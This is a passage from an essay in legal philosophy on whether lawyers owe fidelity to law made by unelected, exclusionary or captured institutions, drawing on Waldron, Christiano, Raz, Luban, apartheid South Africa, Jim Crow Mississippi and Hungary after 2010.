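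Fuller conceded that his principles were neutral about a law's aims on a wide range of issues, though he believed they made oppression much harder. The political theorist Judith Shklar called the principles "perfectly compatible with governments of a most repressive and irrational sort". She thought they might even make such a government more efficient and more attractive to those who benefit from it.

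Dyzenhaus sides with Fuller, arguing that lawyers can find resources in any legal order to contest what the powerful do. He discusses *Somerset v. Stewart*, a 1772 English case about an enslaved man whose owner had brought him to England and wanted to ship him out again. Lord Mansfield held that nobody could compel Somerset to leave, because slavery was so odious that only positive law could support it. Somerset went free because the court demanded an explicit rule and his owner had none to show. This was a real achievement for legality, but a parliament in which no enslaved person had a voice could have enacted such a rule the following year, in clear and general terms. Somerset's lawyers would then have had little basis in Fuller's principles for opposing it. Those principles secure the application of law, but the hearing, the equal respect and the chance to try again have to come from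 something else, and democracy is the obvious candidate.

### A government that nobody elected

Suppose a small country has never held an election. A hereditary ruler appoints its ministers from an able and honest civil service. Before the ministers issue a law, they publish a draft, hold hearings in every district and answer objections in writing, and they often change the draft as a result. The judges are independent. The government issues three laws. The traffic law requires everyone to drive on the right and keep below ninety kilometres an hour on country roads. The contract law makes a sale of land binding only if the parties put it in writing. The press law requires every newspaper to hold a licence, which the ministry may withdraw if the paper weakens confidence in public institutions.

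This government does well on most of the five requirements, at least until the press law takes effect. People can object, the laws are public and stable, officials follow them, and anyone who dislikes the contract law can petition for another. The difficulty is equal respect, because the ministers decide how much influence a farmer's objection has but need nobody's permission to act on their own views. The need for a settlement would excuse this if the country had no other way to reach one, but many similar countries hold elections and still have contract law. Equal respect therefore already favors democracy. How strongly it does so depends on what is disrespectful about competent people ruling others after listening to them, which Waldron, Raz and the political philosopher Thomas Christiano explain differently.

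### Waldron on majority decision

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron starts, as Wendel does, from good-faith disagreement about justice. Any collective decision will override some views that deserve serious attention. It can still respect the people who hold those views if the procedure doesn't treat their disagreement as ignorance or wickedness and gives their views as much weight as anyone else's. Waldron thinks majority decision does this because it gives each person's view the most weight possible while weighing everyone's equally.

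If a council of nine votes by simple majority on whether to replace an old law, five votes decide the matter either way. If the council requires a two-thirds majority, six members must want the change, so four who like the old law defeat five who don't, and each of the four counts for more than each of the five. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. The proof does not extend to three or more options, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes may then be able to choose the winner.

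Consultation can't replace a vote on Waldron's argument. The ministers may weigh every objection carefully, but only as advice, and if they and the farmers still disagree after the hearings, the ministers' view prevails because it is theirs. So if we follow Waldron's argument strictly, none of the three laws has the authority that a majority would have given it. A lawyer should still tell her client to drive on the right. Simon, who doubts most claims about exclusionary reasons, finds the idea exceptionally powerful for rules like this one, where having a common practice matters more than having the best one. But the lawyer's reason is the oncoming traffic, not the ministers' decision, and she would give the same advice if everyone drove on the right by custom. She has a similar reason to respect the contract law when the other party has relied on it. The press law has no such support, since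 printing a newspaper without a licence doesn't create a danger like that of driving on the wrong side of the road.

English contract law makes this verdict awkward for Waldron. Unelected judges built up most of it over several centuries, and English lawyers do not seem to think that they owe it less than they owe a statute. A defender of Waldron could reply that Parliament can change any of it and has chosen to leave most of it alone. That reply is fair, but it requires only that an elected body be able to revise the law, whoever made it. This is a weaker demand than the one Waldron's argument seemed to support, though it would still exclude the small country, which has no such body.

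Waldron's argument is harder to apply when an elected parliament passes the same press law by a majority of one after open debate. He could object that the law damages the debate on which the next majority depends. But he also insists that people disagree reasonably about rights, so he opposes letting judges strike down legislation in societies whose democratic institutions work well and whose citizens take rights seriously. Given that view, it would be hard for him to say that a lawyer in such a society owes the press law nothing. Kim makes the general point that democracy, like formal legality, is a procedure that can produce oppressive laws.

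### Christiano on public equality

Christiano also bases democratic authority on equality, but in a way that limits that authority. In his book *The Constitution of Equality*, he argued that members of a society must treat one another as equals in a way that each of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, Ten's (2011) commentary on the book, gives one reason why rulers' good intentions do not satisfy this principle. People's beliefs about important matters tend to favour their own interests, so a group that imposes its beliefs on others will probably subordinate their interests to its own. For example, ministers who travel by car may sincerely think that few people need pedestrian crossings.

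People disagree about what equality requires in tax law or housing law, so they can't all see those laws as treating them as equals, but they can see that the framework within which they argue does. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) gives this framework three parts: an equal say in making the law; liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience, association and expression; and an economic minimum. Within it, citizens may fight for their own ideas of justice, however controversial, and the outcome can bind those who lose even if it is seriously unjust.

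The limit comes from the same principle. When an assembly knowingly passes a law that violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, its decision no longer expresses the equality of citizens on which its authority depended. Christiano says that the violation undercuts the law's authority rather than outweighing it. He gives the example of a legislature that forbids one citizen, who has done no wrong, to vote in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some weight simply because it was democratic, he argues, this one should outweigh a single person's interest in voting once or twice. Yet even a violation this minor, if clear, can justify overturning the decision, so he concludes that the decision had no weight to begin with.

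The duty to obey such a law therefore lapses. A critic might reply that the weight of a democratic decision depends on what it is about, so a decision to exclude one voter for no reason has almost no weight. But if it had any weight, an official who let the citizen vote would still have something to apologise for, and it is difficult to see what the official would owe the legislature.

Another critic, Corey Brettschneider, worried that if authority can vanish in this way, democracy must be only a tool for protecting equality. Christiano answers that a thing can be good in itself even if it is good only under certain conditions. Pleasure is usually good for its own sake, but one may think that a sadist's pleasure isn't good at all. Ten points out that when one law loses its authority, the legislature's other statutes still bind. There may also be practical reasons to obey even the offending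 law, such as the damage that disobedience would do to the rest of the legal system.

Christiano's account gives much the same result as Waldron's for the small country's traffic and contract laws. The ministers consult people without giving them an equal say, and everyone can see this. Ten points out that on Christiano's theory even a dictatorship that kept every group's interests above a decent minimum would clearly violate public equality. The lawyer therefore has practical reasons to respect these two laws, but she does not owe them the respect due to a decision among equals. Christiano and Waldron disagree about the press law. It attacks a core liberal right, so on Christiano's account it would have no authority over her even if an elected parliament had passed it.

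Christiano would allow a non-democratic institution if a democracy persistently violated public equality and there was good reason to think the alternative would do much better. He doubts that there is often good reason to think so. He cites studies which suggest that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies do, and he calls hierarchies that consult people decently "social and political anomalies". This makes the small country improbable, but a lawyer who lives in such a country must still decide what she owes its laws.

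The framework's boundaries are less secure. Christiano includes an economic minimum because people need some resources to use their rights. Ten replies that they also need a reasonable education, and that once education counts, a great many ordinary policy failures weaken a democracy's authority. That starts to blur the distinction between a fair procedure and a fair outcome, on which the whole argument depends. The press law raises a similar problem. Democracies license broadcasters and enforce libel law, and people disagree in good faith about which restrictions reach the core of free expression. Christiano holds that a democracy loses authority only through clear violations. This resolves the case of a licence that a ministry can withdraw because a paper criticised it, but perhaps not that of a ban on false reports during an epidemic.

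### Raz's service conception

Elections have no special place in Raz's account. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities must serve the people under them, and he set out its main steps in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A government should base its directives on reasons that people already have, such as a driver's reason not to hit anyone. It has authority over a person if she is likely to act on those reasons better by following its directives than by working out for herself what to do. The directive then replaces her own calculation, which is the exclusionary effect that Wendel borrowed for law. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself, as most people would agree it is when setting a speed limit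 but not when choosing a spouse.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, although her neighbours are. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that do not morally bind some of the people they are supposed to govern, and raises the possibility that democratic states have fewer of them.

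The unelected government does better under this test than under Waldron's or Christiano's. Its rule about which side of the road to use binds drivers, because they could not settle on a side by each reasoning alone. It is less certain that the speed limit binds them. If Simon is right about speeding, a skilled driver on an empty road may gain nothing by keeping to ninety. The contract law binds buyers and sellers who would otherwise quarrel over what they had said to each other. The press law almost certainly does not bind editors. They have reason to print what is true and matters to their readers, and a ministry with mistakes to hide is a poor judge of what to print. People also have good reason to decide for themselves what to think of their government.

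The press law's failure affects the other two laws. The ministers know where the dangerous junctions are partly because newspapers report the accidents. If editors become afraid to print such stories, the ministers will make worse traffic law, and drivers will have less evidence for judging whether they still do better by following it. Hearings in every district won't help much if the people who attend have read only what the ministry permits.

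Many philosophers think Raz explains the wrong thing. Dagger distinguishes being an authority on a subject from being in authority over people. An engineer who understands junctions better than anyone else has no right to direct traffic at one just because of that knowledge. Raz can answer that the engineer, unlike the government, lacks the power to coordinate drivers. But this answer makes the right to rule depend on expertise and power, and leaves open whether the ministers were entitled to either. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the service conception cannot explain why a democratic decision might give people a moral reason to comply apart from its good results. On that conception, a parliament and the ministers would have the same authority if they issued identical contract laws that worked equally well. The farmers in the small country could not then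 challenge the ministers' authority on the ground that they had never had a vote.

The test is also hard for a lawyer to use. Suppose two neighbours shake hands on the sale of a field, but the seller then gets a better offer and backs out on the ground that nothing was put in writing. The buyer asks her lawyer to backdate a deed. The promise was real and the law helps the seller break it, so the buyer might well act better on her reasons by ignoring the law. Raz would reply that a rule must be tested over many cases, since a rule tested case by case could never replace anyone's own calculations. But someone has to choose which cases to include. The writing requirement probably does well across all land sales, but it may do badly across sales between neighbours who shook hands in front of witnesses. A lawyer who chooses the narrower set and backdates the deed has made the sort of private judgment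 that Wendel wanted to keep out of lawyers' work.

For this reason Wendel cannot base the law's authority on Raz's service conception. To apply it, people must agree on what reasons they have and who serves those reasons best, and the burdens of judgment lead them to disagree about both. Someone who thinks the housing statute is cruel will not accept that following it helps him act better on the reasons he has, but he may accept that he had the same vote as everyone else. Wendel therefore needs a fair procedure that treats people with equal respect, which requires elections wherever a country could hold them and still settle its disputes. This gives him good reason to refer, as he does in his book, to a "reasonably well-functioning democratic political order".

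The lawyer in the small country still owes the truth to an honest judge and fair dealing to a buyer who relied on the contract law. But she owes these duties to particular people, and they would not oblige her to read a doubtful clause in the way that best serves the ministers' purposes. If the country had just come through a civil war, and an election would probably restart it, the need for a settlement might excuse the ministers from holding an election. The excuse would last only until an election became workable, and the ministers would have an interest in thinking it was not yet workable.

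## Law that excludes some of those it governs

The ministers of the small country denied everyone a vote. More often, governments have let some people vote and excluded others, sometimes most of the population. For those who can vote, lawmaking can come close to meeting all five requirements, with open debate, published laws and elections that the government may lose. Those who can't vote live under the same laws and have none of this. Wendel asks people to respect a law they dislike because they had a fair chance to stop it, so he cannot ask this of someone who had no chance. It is harder to say what a lawyer who could vote owes such a law.

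### Two legislatures

In 1890, when about 58 per cent of Mississippi's people were Black, 134 delegates, all but one of them white, wrote a new state constitution and put it into force without a popular vote. The text did not mention race, because the Fifteenth Amendment to the federal Constitution had forbidden states since 1870 to deny anyone the vote on that ground. The new constitution imposed a poll tax of two dollars a year and let the local registrar turn away anyone who could neither read a section of the state constitution nor explain it after hearing it read. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer. Other Southern states soon did much the same. Louisiana had about 130,000 Black voters on its rolls in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. At Alabama's convention in 1901, the presiding officer, John B. Knox, told the delegates that their aim was "to establish white supremacy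 in this State", within the limits of the federal Constitution.

Lawsuits barely changed this. In Dallas County, Alabama, where about 15,000 Black people were old enough to vote, four years of federal litigation raised the number registered from 156 to 383. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults were registered in 1964. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, suspending literacy tests and sending federal examiners to register voters, and by 1967 about 60 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered. For some seventy years before the Act, the Southern legislatures had met, debated and voted in the ordinary way. Their poll taxes also kept many poor white people from voting.

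South Africa openly excluded people by race. The British Parliament's South Africa Act of 1909 reserved the seats in a new national parliament for white men, although only about a fifth of the population was white. In the Cape Province, some Black men and some men of mixed descent, whom the government called Coloured, could vote if they had enough property or income. In 1936 parliament moved the Black voters to a separate roll, which elected three white members, and in 1959 it voted to abolish those seats.

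Removing the Coloured voters took longer, because the 1909 Act required a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. Parliament tried to remove them with simple majorities in 1951, and the country's highest court struck the law down. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled the new seats with its supporters and got its two-thirds majority in 1956. A constitution that took effect in 1984 added an 85-member chamber for Coloured representatives and a 45-member chamber for Indian representatives to the 178-member white chamber. The Black majority had no chamber and first voted in a national election in April 1994.

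White South Africans, meanwhile, voted in competitive elections. In 1948 the National Party, which introduced apartheid, and a smaller ally won 79 of the 153 seats in the lower house with about 42 per cent of the vote. The governing United Party had won more votes than the two combined, but it accepted the result and went into opposition. It could treat the outcome as reasonable for the moment, in Wendel's sense, because it expected to compete in the next election.

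Neither legislature excluded people because of a reasonable disagreement about values. Luban (2008) observes in *The Inevitability of Conscience* that people often fight because they value the same thing, and repeats Francis I of France's remark that he and his rival Charles V were in perfect accord, since both wanted Milan. Black and white Mississippians likewise both wanted a say in who governed the state. The convention of 1890 let white Mississippians win that conflict by removing Black Mississippians from the voter rolls, rather than offering both a fair way to settle it.

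Alabama's registrars were violating the federal Constitution, so a lawyer who challenged their methods in court was being faithful to a higher law. In South Africa, however, the exclusion was legally valid at every level after 1956, so a lawyer who opposed it had no higher law to cite. If she owed no fidelity to the parliament's statutes, it was because her duty had lapsed.

### Loyalty to rules and loyalty to people

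In his review of Wendel's book, Luban explains why exclusion might release even a lawyer who has the vote from the duty of fidelity to law. He starts by distinguishing two meanings of "fidelity". Interpretive fidelity is a kind of accuracy, which a translator shows by conveying what a novel says and a pianist by playing what the composer wrote. Personal fidelity is what old friends show when they make sacrifices to stand by each other.

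Luban agrees with Wendel that lawyers owe the law interpretive fidelity. A lawyer who tells her client that a statute permits what it forbids has misread it, whatever she thinks of the statute. But interpreting a law accurately gives nobody a reason to comply with it. A pianist can play every note correctly, decide that the piece is dreadful and never play it again without being unfaithful to the score. A duty to respect the law needs something more like loyalty, and Luban denies that a person can be loyal to law, because a body of norms is the wrong kind of thing for such a relationship. If a lawyer owes loyalty at all, she owes it to the other members of her community.

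Loyalty of this kind depends on reciprocity. A shopkeeper pays a tax she voted against, and her neighbours put up with a licensing law she supported and they did not. If the law systematically discriminates against some people, they bear the burdens of other people's decisions and get nothing similar back. Reciprocity is then missing, and so is the loyalty that depends on it. Luban concludes that the "unconditional obedience" he finds in Wendel's book is unjustified in such cases. The phrase is unfair to Wendel, who treats the lawyer's duty as a presumption, but a presumptive duty also needs a basis.

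People often speak of loyalty to causes and principles. Luban could accept this and still ask whom a disloyal lawyer wrongs. In the housing case, the false birth date wronged the people who had argued and voted over the statute, not the statute itself. Some loyalties, such as a mother's to her newborn, need no return. But citizens who have never met are more like business partners, and a partner who takes all the profits cannot expect the others to keep covering the losses.

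Interpretive fidelity survives this argument, but it may require less of a lawyer than the excluding parliament would like. In *Edwin Cameron and the politics of legal space*, Dyzenhaus recalls a 1982 debate with Cameron, a South African lawyer who later became a judge. Cameron had attacked L. C. Steyn, a former chief justice, for judgments that supported the government's racial policy and let it act as it chose on security. Cameron preferred Oliver Schreiner, a liberal judge whom the government had passed over for chief justice. Dyzenhaus replied that both judges had been faithful to freedom and dignity as they understood them, and that nobody could show one understanding to be better. He began to change his mind two years later at Oxford, when his supervisor, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, read his analysis of similar judgments and asked which judge he thought was right. If one of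 them can be right, a lawyer may read a doubtful clause in favour of the people it burdens and still be accurate, though she has no such choice when the clause is clear.

Luban's argument concerns how the law treats people and Wendel's premise concerns how it is made, so a person may have a stronger complaint under one than under the other. Ashley's *A Healthy Disrespect for the Law* gives the example of a 2019 Quebec statute that bans religious clothing for teachers, judges and other public employees. The legislature protected the statute from challenge by invoking a constitutional clause that lets it override certain rights. A teacher who wears a hijab can vote against the government that passed the statute. An engineer on a work visa cannot vote, but Quebec's other laws may treat her as well as they treat anyone. The teacher has the stronger complaint under Luban's argument, at least if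 the statute is part of a pattern, and the engineer has the stronger one under Wendel's. In Mississippi and South Africa the same people had both complaints, because those without votes could not stop the legislature from discriminating against them.

### Whose duty lapses

Suppose that in 1962 a white lawyer in Johannesburg has two clients. The first is a Black factory worker. Under the law on urban areas, as parliament amended it in 1952, a Black person who stayed in a town for more than 72 hours without permission committed a crime unless an exception applied. One exception covered people who had worked there for the same employer for ten years without a break. Her client has worked for his employer for nine years and eight months, and the police have arrested him. The second client is a white dealer who sold a second-hand lorry to a white grocer. The engine has failed, and a letter in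 the dealer's files shows that he knew it would.

If the duty of fidelity lapsed only for the excluded, a view based on an objection to racial exclusion would assign professional duties by race. The worker would owe the urban areas law nothing, but his lawyer, who could vote, would owe it full fidelity. A Black colleague who took over the case would have no such duty, even though the client, the charge and the court were the same.

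It also gives white voters too much. Wasserstrom's objection to lawyers who override the voters has little force here, because the vote was fair only among white people, and they were deciding where somebody else could live. Luban borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum in which a batter in a neighbourhood baseball game hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The hit counts as a home run under the rules of baseball, but the batter still has to pay for the glass. We can extend the example so that the players hold a fair vote and decide, by nine to eight, that the neighbour should pay. The eight who lost have no duty to help collect the money. They may owe it to the others to accept a vote on who bats next, but the players had no right to decide the neighbour's liability among themselves.

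The worker's complaint is that he had no part in making the law, and that complaint is just as good when the lawyer works for somebody else. This counts against one possible view, that the duty lapses only for the excluded and any lawyer who acts for them. That view releases the worker's lawyer but leaves the prosecutor fully bound to a law that no longer binds her opponent. It would also bind the lawyer of a white landowner who wanted to use the same law to remove Black families from his property.

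The remaining answer is that the duty lapses for everyone. Ashley's position points this way, holding that a violently unjust legal system, such as that of the American South under slavery, deserves nothing but contempt. Ashley adds that if lawyers are specially responsible for keeping a legal system going, they are also specially responsible for its injustices. This argument applies to the white lawyer, who can't excuse herself by saying that she only worked there. But if her duty has lapsed altogether, the law gives her no reason to keep the letter about the lorry rather than burn it, and the grocer loses his case because parliament excluded someone else.

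Burning the letter is wrong partly because the grocer and the court rely on the dealer's lawyer to keep the profession's rules. Luban argues that people who hold themselves out as lawyers lead others to rely on them in this way, and that only a serious reason can justify disappointing them. The exclusion of Black voters gives her no reason to let the grocer and the court down. Luban's account of loyalty gives another reason not to burn the letter. The dealer and the grocer have lived under the same law of sale, each had a vote, and each has had to accept losing under rules from which he usually gains, so the reciprocity between them is intact. If loyalty is something individuals owe one another, it can fail between white voters and the factory worker and still hold between the dealer and the grocer.

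So it seems better to ask whom a law burdens than which lawyers are bound. Even the prosecutor owes no fidelity to the urban areas law as it applies to the worker, though everyone still owes it to the law of sale as it applies to the lorry. The lapse can also be invoked only on behalf of those whom parliament excluded. An employer who has cheated the worker of his wages cannot plead that the wage law came from an illegitimate parliament, because parliament wronged the worker, not the employer. Nor can the white lawyer in the lorry case use the worker's exclusion to benefit her client.

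Contracts between insiders can also affect outsiders. Suppose one white farmer sells his land to another and promises that the Black families living on it will be gone by June. Both men had votes, and both signed. The buyer can fairly insist on the price and the boundaries, but the promise about the families, like the players' vote on the window, was made without the consent of the people it affects. A lawyer would have to treat some clauses of the contract as binding and others as not. This is awkward, but courts in many countries do something similar when they strike an illegal term from a contract and enforce the rest.

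In a 1998 submission that Dyzenhaus quotes, Cameron made a broader charge. He wrote that every lawyer who took part in the apartheid legal system helped to legitimate it and was complicit, including commercial lawyers who thought themselves neutral and even those who fought apartheid in court. If he is right, the lawyer in the lorry case was helping to make the system look respectable while she dealt honestly with the grocer. Her complicity is a reason to change the work she does or to speak out, but it doesn't permit her to cheat him. It also limits how she can justify her work. Luban and Wendel point out that lawyers appeal to the value of legal institutions to explain why they set their own moral beliefs aside. She can say this to the grocer if an honest defence of the dealer succeeds, but the families on the farm could fairly reject it.

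### Exclusions that every democracy practises

Every known lawmaking procedure excludes someone. Infants cannot vote, and neither can people not yet born who will live beside the waste that a parliament buries today. Most countries exclude resident foreigners from national elections, and many exclude prisoners. If every exclusion counted as Mississippi's does, every country's law would have the same defect.

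The number of people excluded is a poor guide to whether an exclusion is disqualifying. In 1960 about 30 per cent of Alabama's people were Black, and well over a third were under twenty-one, then the voting age. The age limit kept more people from voting than racial discrimination did, yet it did not wrong them in the same way. Christiano's case, in which the legislature bars one citizen from voting for no reason, suggests that a very small exclusion can be disqualifying.

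The test for unequal treatment in lawmaking was whether a country could end the inequality and still reach decisions that last. Excluding infants and future people passes this test, since no reform could let them vote, but many other exclusions fail it. Maine and Vermont let prisoners vote, South Africa's Constitutional Court required the government to let them vote in 1999, and New Zealand has let permanent residents vote since 1975. Other countries could do the same. Perhaps they should, but it is hard to believe that a lawyer for a prisoner serving eighteen months in England is in the same position as the factory worker's lawyer.

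One difference between the prisoner and the factory worker is that the prisoner will be out in eighteen months. Children grow up, and many foreigners can become citizens, but the factory worker could not expect to become white. The prospect of gaining the vote must be realistic, since even a Black Mississippian could in theory pass the registrar's test. The legislature must also not be able to remove the problem by reclassifying people as foreigners. From 1976 the South African government declared four of its "homelands", areas it had set aside for Black people, to be independent states. It took South African citizenship from the millions of people it assigned to them, many of whom lived elsewhere, so a woman born in Johannesburg could become a foreigner there under South African law. Even a realistic prospect of gaining the vote is not enough by itself. A law that let Black citizens vote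 only at fifty would give them that prospect, but it would insult them until then.

Whether an exclusion insults people may depend on the reason for it. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 also took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes, as many democracies do now. The list included theft, arson and bigamy, but not murder or rape, which the state added only in 1968. In 1896 the state's supreme court explained that the convention had chosen offences to which it thought Black people were prone. A government could not give that reason to the people it excluded and still claim to respect them as equals. But governments can always find a reason that sounds better. In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women did not need the vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests, and many men who benefited from the exclusion probably believed it.

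How voters use an exclusion is harder to disguise. Every voter was once a child, so a harsh law on schoolchildren usually comes from people who lived under something similar. White voters, by contrast, never had to carry the worker's papers or leave town after 72 hours. Luban's reciprocity applies here again, and people need to agree on less to apply it than to accept a theory of the franchise. Luban argues that people who disagree about the good life nearly all recognise the great evils, including imprisonment, homelessness and exile. People who disagree about whether foreigners should vote can still see that a law expelling a man from the city where he works burdens him, and that the voters have exempted themselves from it.

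By itself, this test would excuse a parliament that kept Black people from voting and then taxed and policed everyone alike. That parliament would still violate Christiano's public equality. But if its laws did treat everyone alike, a lawyer would seldom need to know whether her duty had lapsed, because she would have the same practical reasons to follow the laws as the lawyer in the small country. The duty clearly lapses where a country could include someone but gives them no realistic prospect of joining and burdens them in ways that voters do not share.

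On this view, a child has no claim that could support a lapse in the lawyer's duty, and the English prisoner has at most a weak one. People in 2150 may suffer a terrible injustice from buried waste, but no procedure could have given them a vote, so their case depends on what the law does to them. A foreigner who has lived in a country for thirty years with no path to citizenship has a strong claim against a statute that bars foreigners from owning a shop, but hardly any against the speed limit. Her lawyer could owe no fidelity to the shop statute but still owe the same fidelity as before to the ordinary law of sale. A modern democracy can therefore have such an exclusion in its law without releasing every lawyer in the country from the duty of fidelity.

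People inside the procedure may fail to see any of this. In 1968 H. R. Hahlo and Ellison Kahn, law professors in Johannesburg, published the textbook from which Dyzenhaus later learned South African law. They discussed whether an extremely unjust statute could be valid, and found it "difficult to imagine" that their own courts would ever face the question. The apartheid statutes were then fully in force. Both the statutes and the voting rules were public, so the professors did not lack information.

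## Law made by captured institutions

Even where every adult can vote, a small group may get the law it wants. Capture occurs when a group controls a lawmaking or law-applying body and uses it for the group's own ends while keeping the body's legal form. Sometimes an industry wins a favourable statute from a legislature that otherwise works. Sometimes officeholders use their lawful powers to take over the courts, electoral rules or regulators that are supposed to check them. In his book, Wendel answers the complaint about the industry's statute, but his answer depends on features of a working legislature that a government can remove.

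### A statute for Disney

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Copyright Term Extension Act, which added twenty years to copyrights already in force. The first Mickey Mouse cartoon released to the public, from 1928, would have become free to copy in 2004, but the Act delayed this until 2024. Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create things, and the extension could not encourage the creation of works that already existed. Disney and other owners of valuable old works lobbied for it because they stood to gain a great deal. An ordinary reader or schoolteacher would lose only a few dollars a year, so hardly anyone had a reason to pay for lobbyists against it.

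Wendel thinks the Act is stupid and calls it "a blatant sop to a few powerful companies", but he still holds that lawyers owe it fidelity. Suppose a small publisher wants to print the poems Robert Frost published in 1923, which would have entered the public domain in 1999 without the Act. Her lawyer may advise her to buy a licence, wait, lobby Congress or challenge the Act in court, but he may not treat the Act as void or help her evade it. Eric Eldred, who published old books online and wanted to add Frost's poems, challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court ruled against him seven to two in 2003.

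Wendel defends this position partly by pointing out that nobody can design a procedure immune to capture by an industry or a well-organised minority. If one successful lobby released lawyers from their duty, the duty would soon lapse in most countries. He adds that if lawyers could disregard captured laws, they would have to judge whether the procedures had been representative, transparent and accessible enough, and they would disagree about that too. The publisher's lawyer would say that Congress had listened only to the owners. Disney's lawyer would reply that Europe had already adopted longer terms and that American authors deserved the same. Deciding between them would require a theory of fair representation, which is at least as controversial as copyright, so the law would leave both disagreements unsettled.

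The point about immunity is weaker than the point about disagreement. Every procedure also excludes someone, yet some exclusions disqualify a procedure, and some forms of capture could too. The problem of an endless regress is more serious because it applies to any test a lawyer might use to identify the bad cases.

### Divorce by perjury

New York's divorce law shows what happens when lawyers make this judgment for themselves. Until 1967 the state granted divorces only for adultery, so couples who simply no longer wanted to be married staged it. The husband would go to a hotel with a hired woman, a photographer would walk in, and a lawyer would present the evidence to a judge. A reform passed in 1966 added other grounds, including cruelty and a long formal separation, but the legislature waited until 2010 to let a spouse end a marriage merely by swearing that it had broken down. By then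 every other state had some form of no-fault divorce.

Simon, who defends the lawyers whom Wendel condemns, argues that the perjury corrected a malfunction in the legislature. In his view, legislators gave too much weight to the Catholic Church, which was well organised and opposed reform. The law also had a class bias, since wealthier people could get divorced in other states. Nevada required only six weeks' residence from 1931. Simon holds more generally that a rule's authority depends partly on how far the process behind it lived up to democratic principles. He would therefore have lawyers examine that process, which Wendel wants them not to do.

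The later history of the law gives Wendel some support. In the years before 2010, the New York State branch of the National Organization for Women, as well as the Church, opposed no-fault divorce. It feared that a husband who could leave at will would no longer have to bargain with a wife who had less money. The organization was concerned about divorce against one spouse's wishes, whereas couples who staged adultery had agreed to divorce, so its opposition does not show that the older law had wide support. But a lawyer who blamed the law's survival on the Church alone would have been taking sides in a dispute about whom the legislature represented, which is the new disagreement Wendel predicted.

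Simon's claim that the perjury brought the law closer to public opinion is also doubtful, because the perjury may have delayed reform. Couples who could get a divorce by paying to stage adultery in a hotel had little reason to write to their legislator, and those who could afford a Nevada divorce had even less. New York was the last state to change its law, though that doesn't prove the perjury was the cause.

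Simon has a stronger argument about the couples themselves. Two people who wanted to separate in 1935 would have had to wait more than thirty years for the first reform. That might be a reason to think that something stronger outweighed the lawyer's duty of candour for some clients, but it is a poor reason to think that the duty had lapsed, because reformers could publish, campaign and stand for office throughout, and the legislature eventually did what they asked.

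### Autocratic legalism

An industry that captures a statute usually leaves the legislature itself unchanged. In *Autocratic Legalism*, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele (2018) describes elected leaders who change the legislature, the courts and the elections themselves. They use an electoral mandate and lawful methods to remove the limits on their own power, a practice she calls autocratic legalism. She adapted the term from Javier Corrales's account of Venezuela, as she explains in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*. In her view, the first sign is a sustained attack, through legal reform and in the name of the voters, on the institutions whose job is to check the leader.

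Such reforms are hard to recognise because democracies differ so much. Some have powerful constitutional courts and others have none, and the retirement age for judges varies. A government can therefore usually find a respectable precedent for each reform. When Poland's government began taking control of the judiciary, it claimed to have copied all its reforms from another member of the European Union, which it did not name. Scheppele's standard is whether a democracy can sustain itself, meaning that the people can keep choosing their leaders, holding them to account and replacing them. Elections alone are not enough for this, and her prerequisites include independent judges, neutral election officials, several effective parties and varied news media.

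Captured institutions need lawyers to write their reforms. In a published conversation, *Why American Lawyers Must Fight Democratic Backsliding* (Wilkins and Cummings, 2025), Scott Cummings, who teaches legal ethics at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes what he calls the "autocratic legal playbook", which has a fast track and a slow road. On the fast track, a leader declares an emergency to suspend the normal rules, as Jair Bolsonaro planned to do after losing Brazil's 2022 election. The slow road consists of smaller changes that weaken the institutions able to check the government. Cummings counts American gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, among these changes, even though the lawyers who design the maps need not intend anything autocratic.

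On either route, a leader needs lawyers to draft the measures and defend them in court. Fidelity to law is a duty towards law that exists, so it gives a ministry lawyer no reason to help write a new statute that will force out independent judges, even though the statute will be valid once enacted.

In *Militant Professionalism*, Cummings (2026) argues that autocrats now target lawyers with particular force, because a leader who controls the profession can define what the law means. He cites Erez Reuveni, a US Justice Department lawyer who admitted in court, as the duty of candour requires, that the government should not have deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The department took him off the case the next day and later fired him. President Trump also issued executive orders against law firms that had acted for his opponents. Four of the firms won permanent injunctions, which the government has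 appealed, while nine other firms promised a billion dollars' worth of free legal work. Where the courts are still independent, lawyers' fidelity to law can help obstruct an aspiring autocrat.

### Hungary after 2010

Scheppele's main example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with 53 per cent of the vote. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele 2022) shows that an electoral law from 1989, written when no party knew whom it would help, turned that vote into 68 per cent of the seats. This was enough to amend the constitution, which required two-thirds of the single chamber.

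In 1994 a coalition with 72 per cent of the seats tried to guard against this. It promised not to abuse its majority and had the constitution amended so that a complete redraft would need four-fifths of parliament. But the four-fifths rule did not cover its own repeal, and Fidesz removed it by a two-thirds vote, one of twelve constitutional amendments in its first year. Fidesz then drafted a new constitution in private. Parliament debated the text for nine days and passed it in April 2011 with only the governing side's votes. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (Halmai 2018) finds that the procedure mostly followed the old constitution's rules, though the four-fifths requirement makes this less clear. It also observes that Fidesz kept institutions such as the Constitutional Court but took away their power.

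Fidesz both added judges to the court and let individuals bring complaints about their rights directly to it. More complaints might well require more judges, so critics could not easily tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it. In 2013 parliament barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. After that, a government with two-thirds of the seats could exempt almost anything from the court's review by writing it into the constitution.

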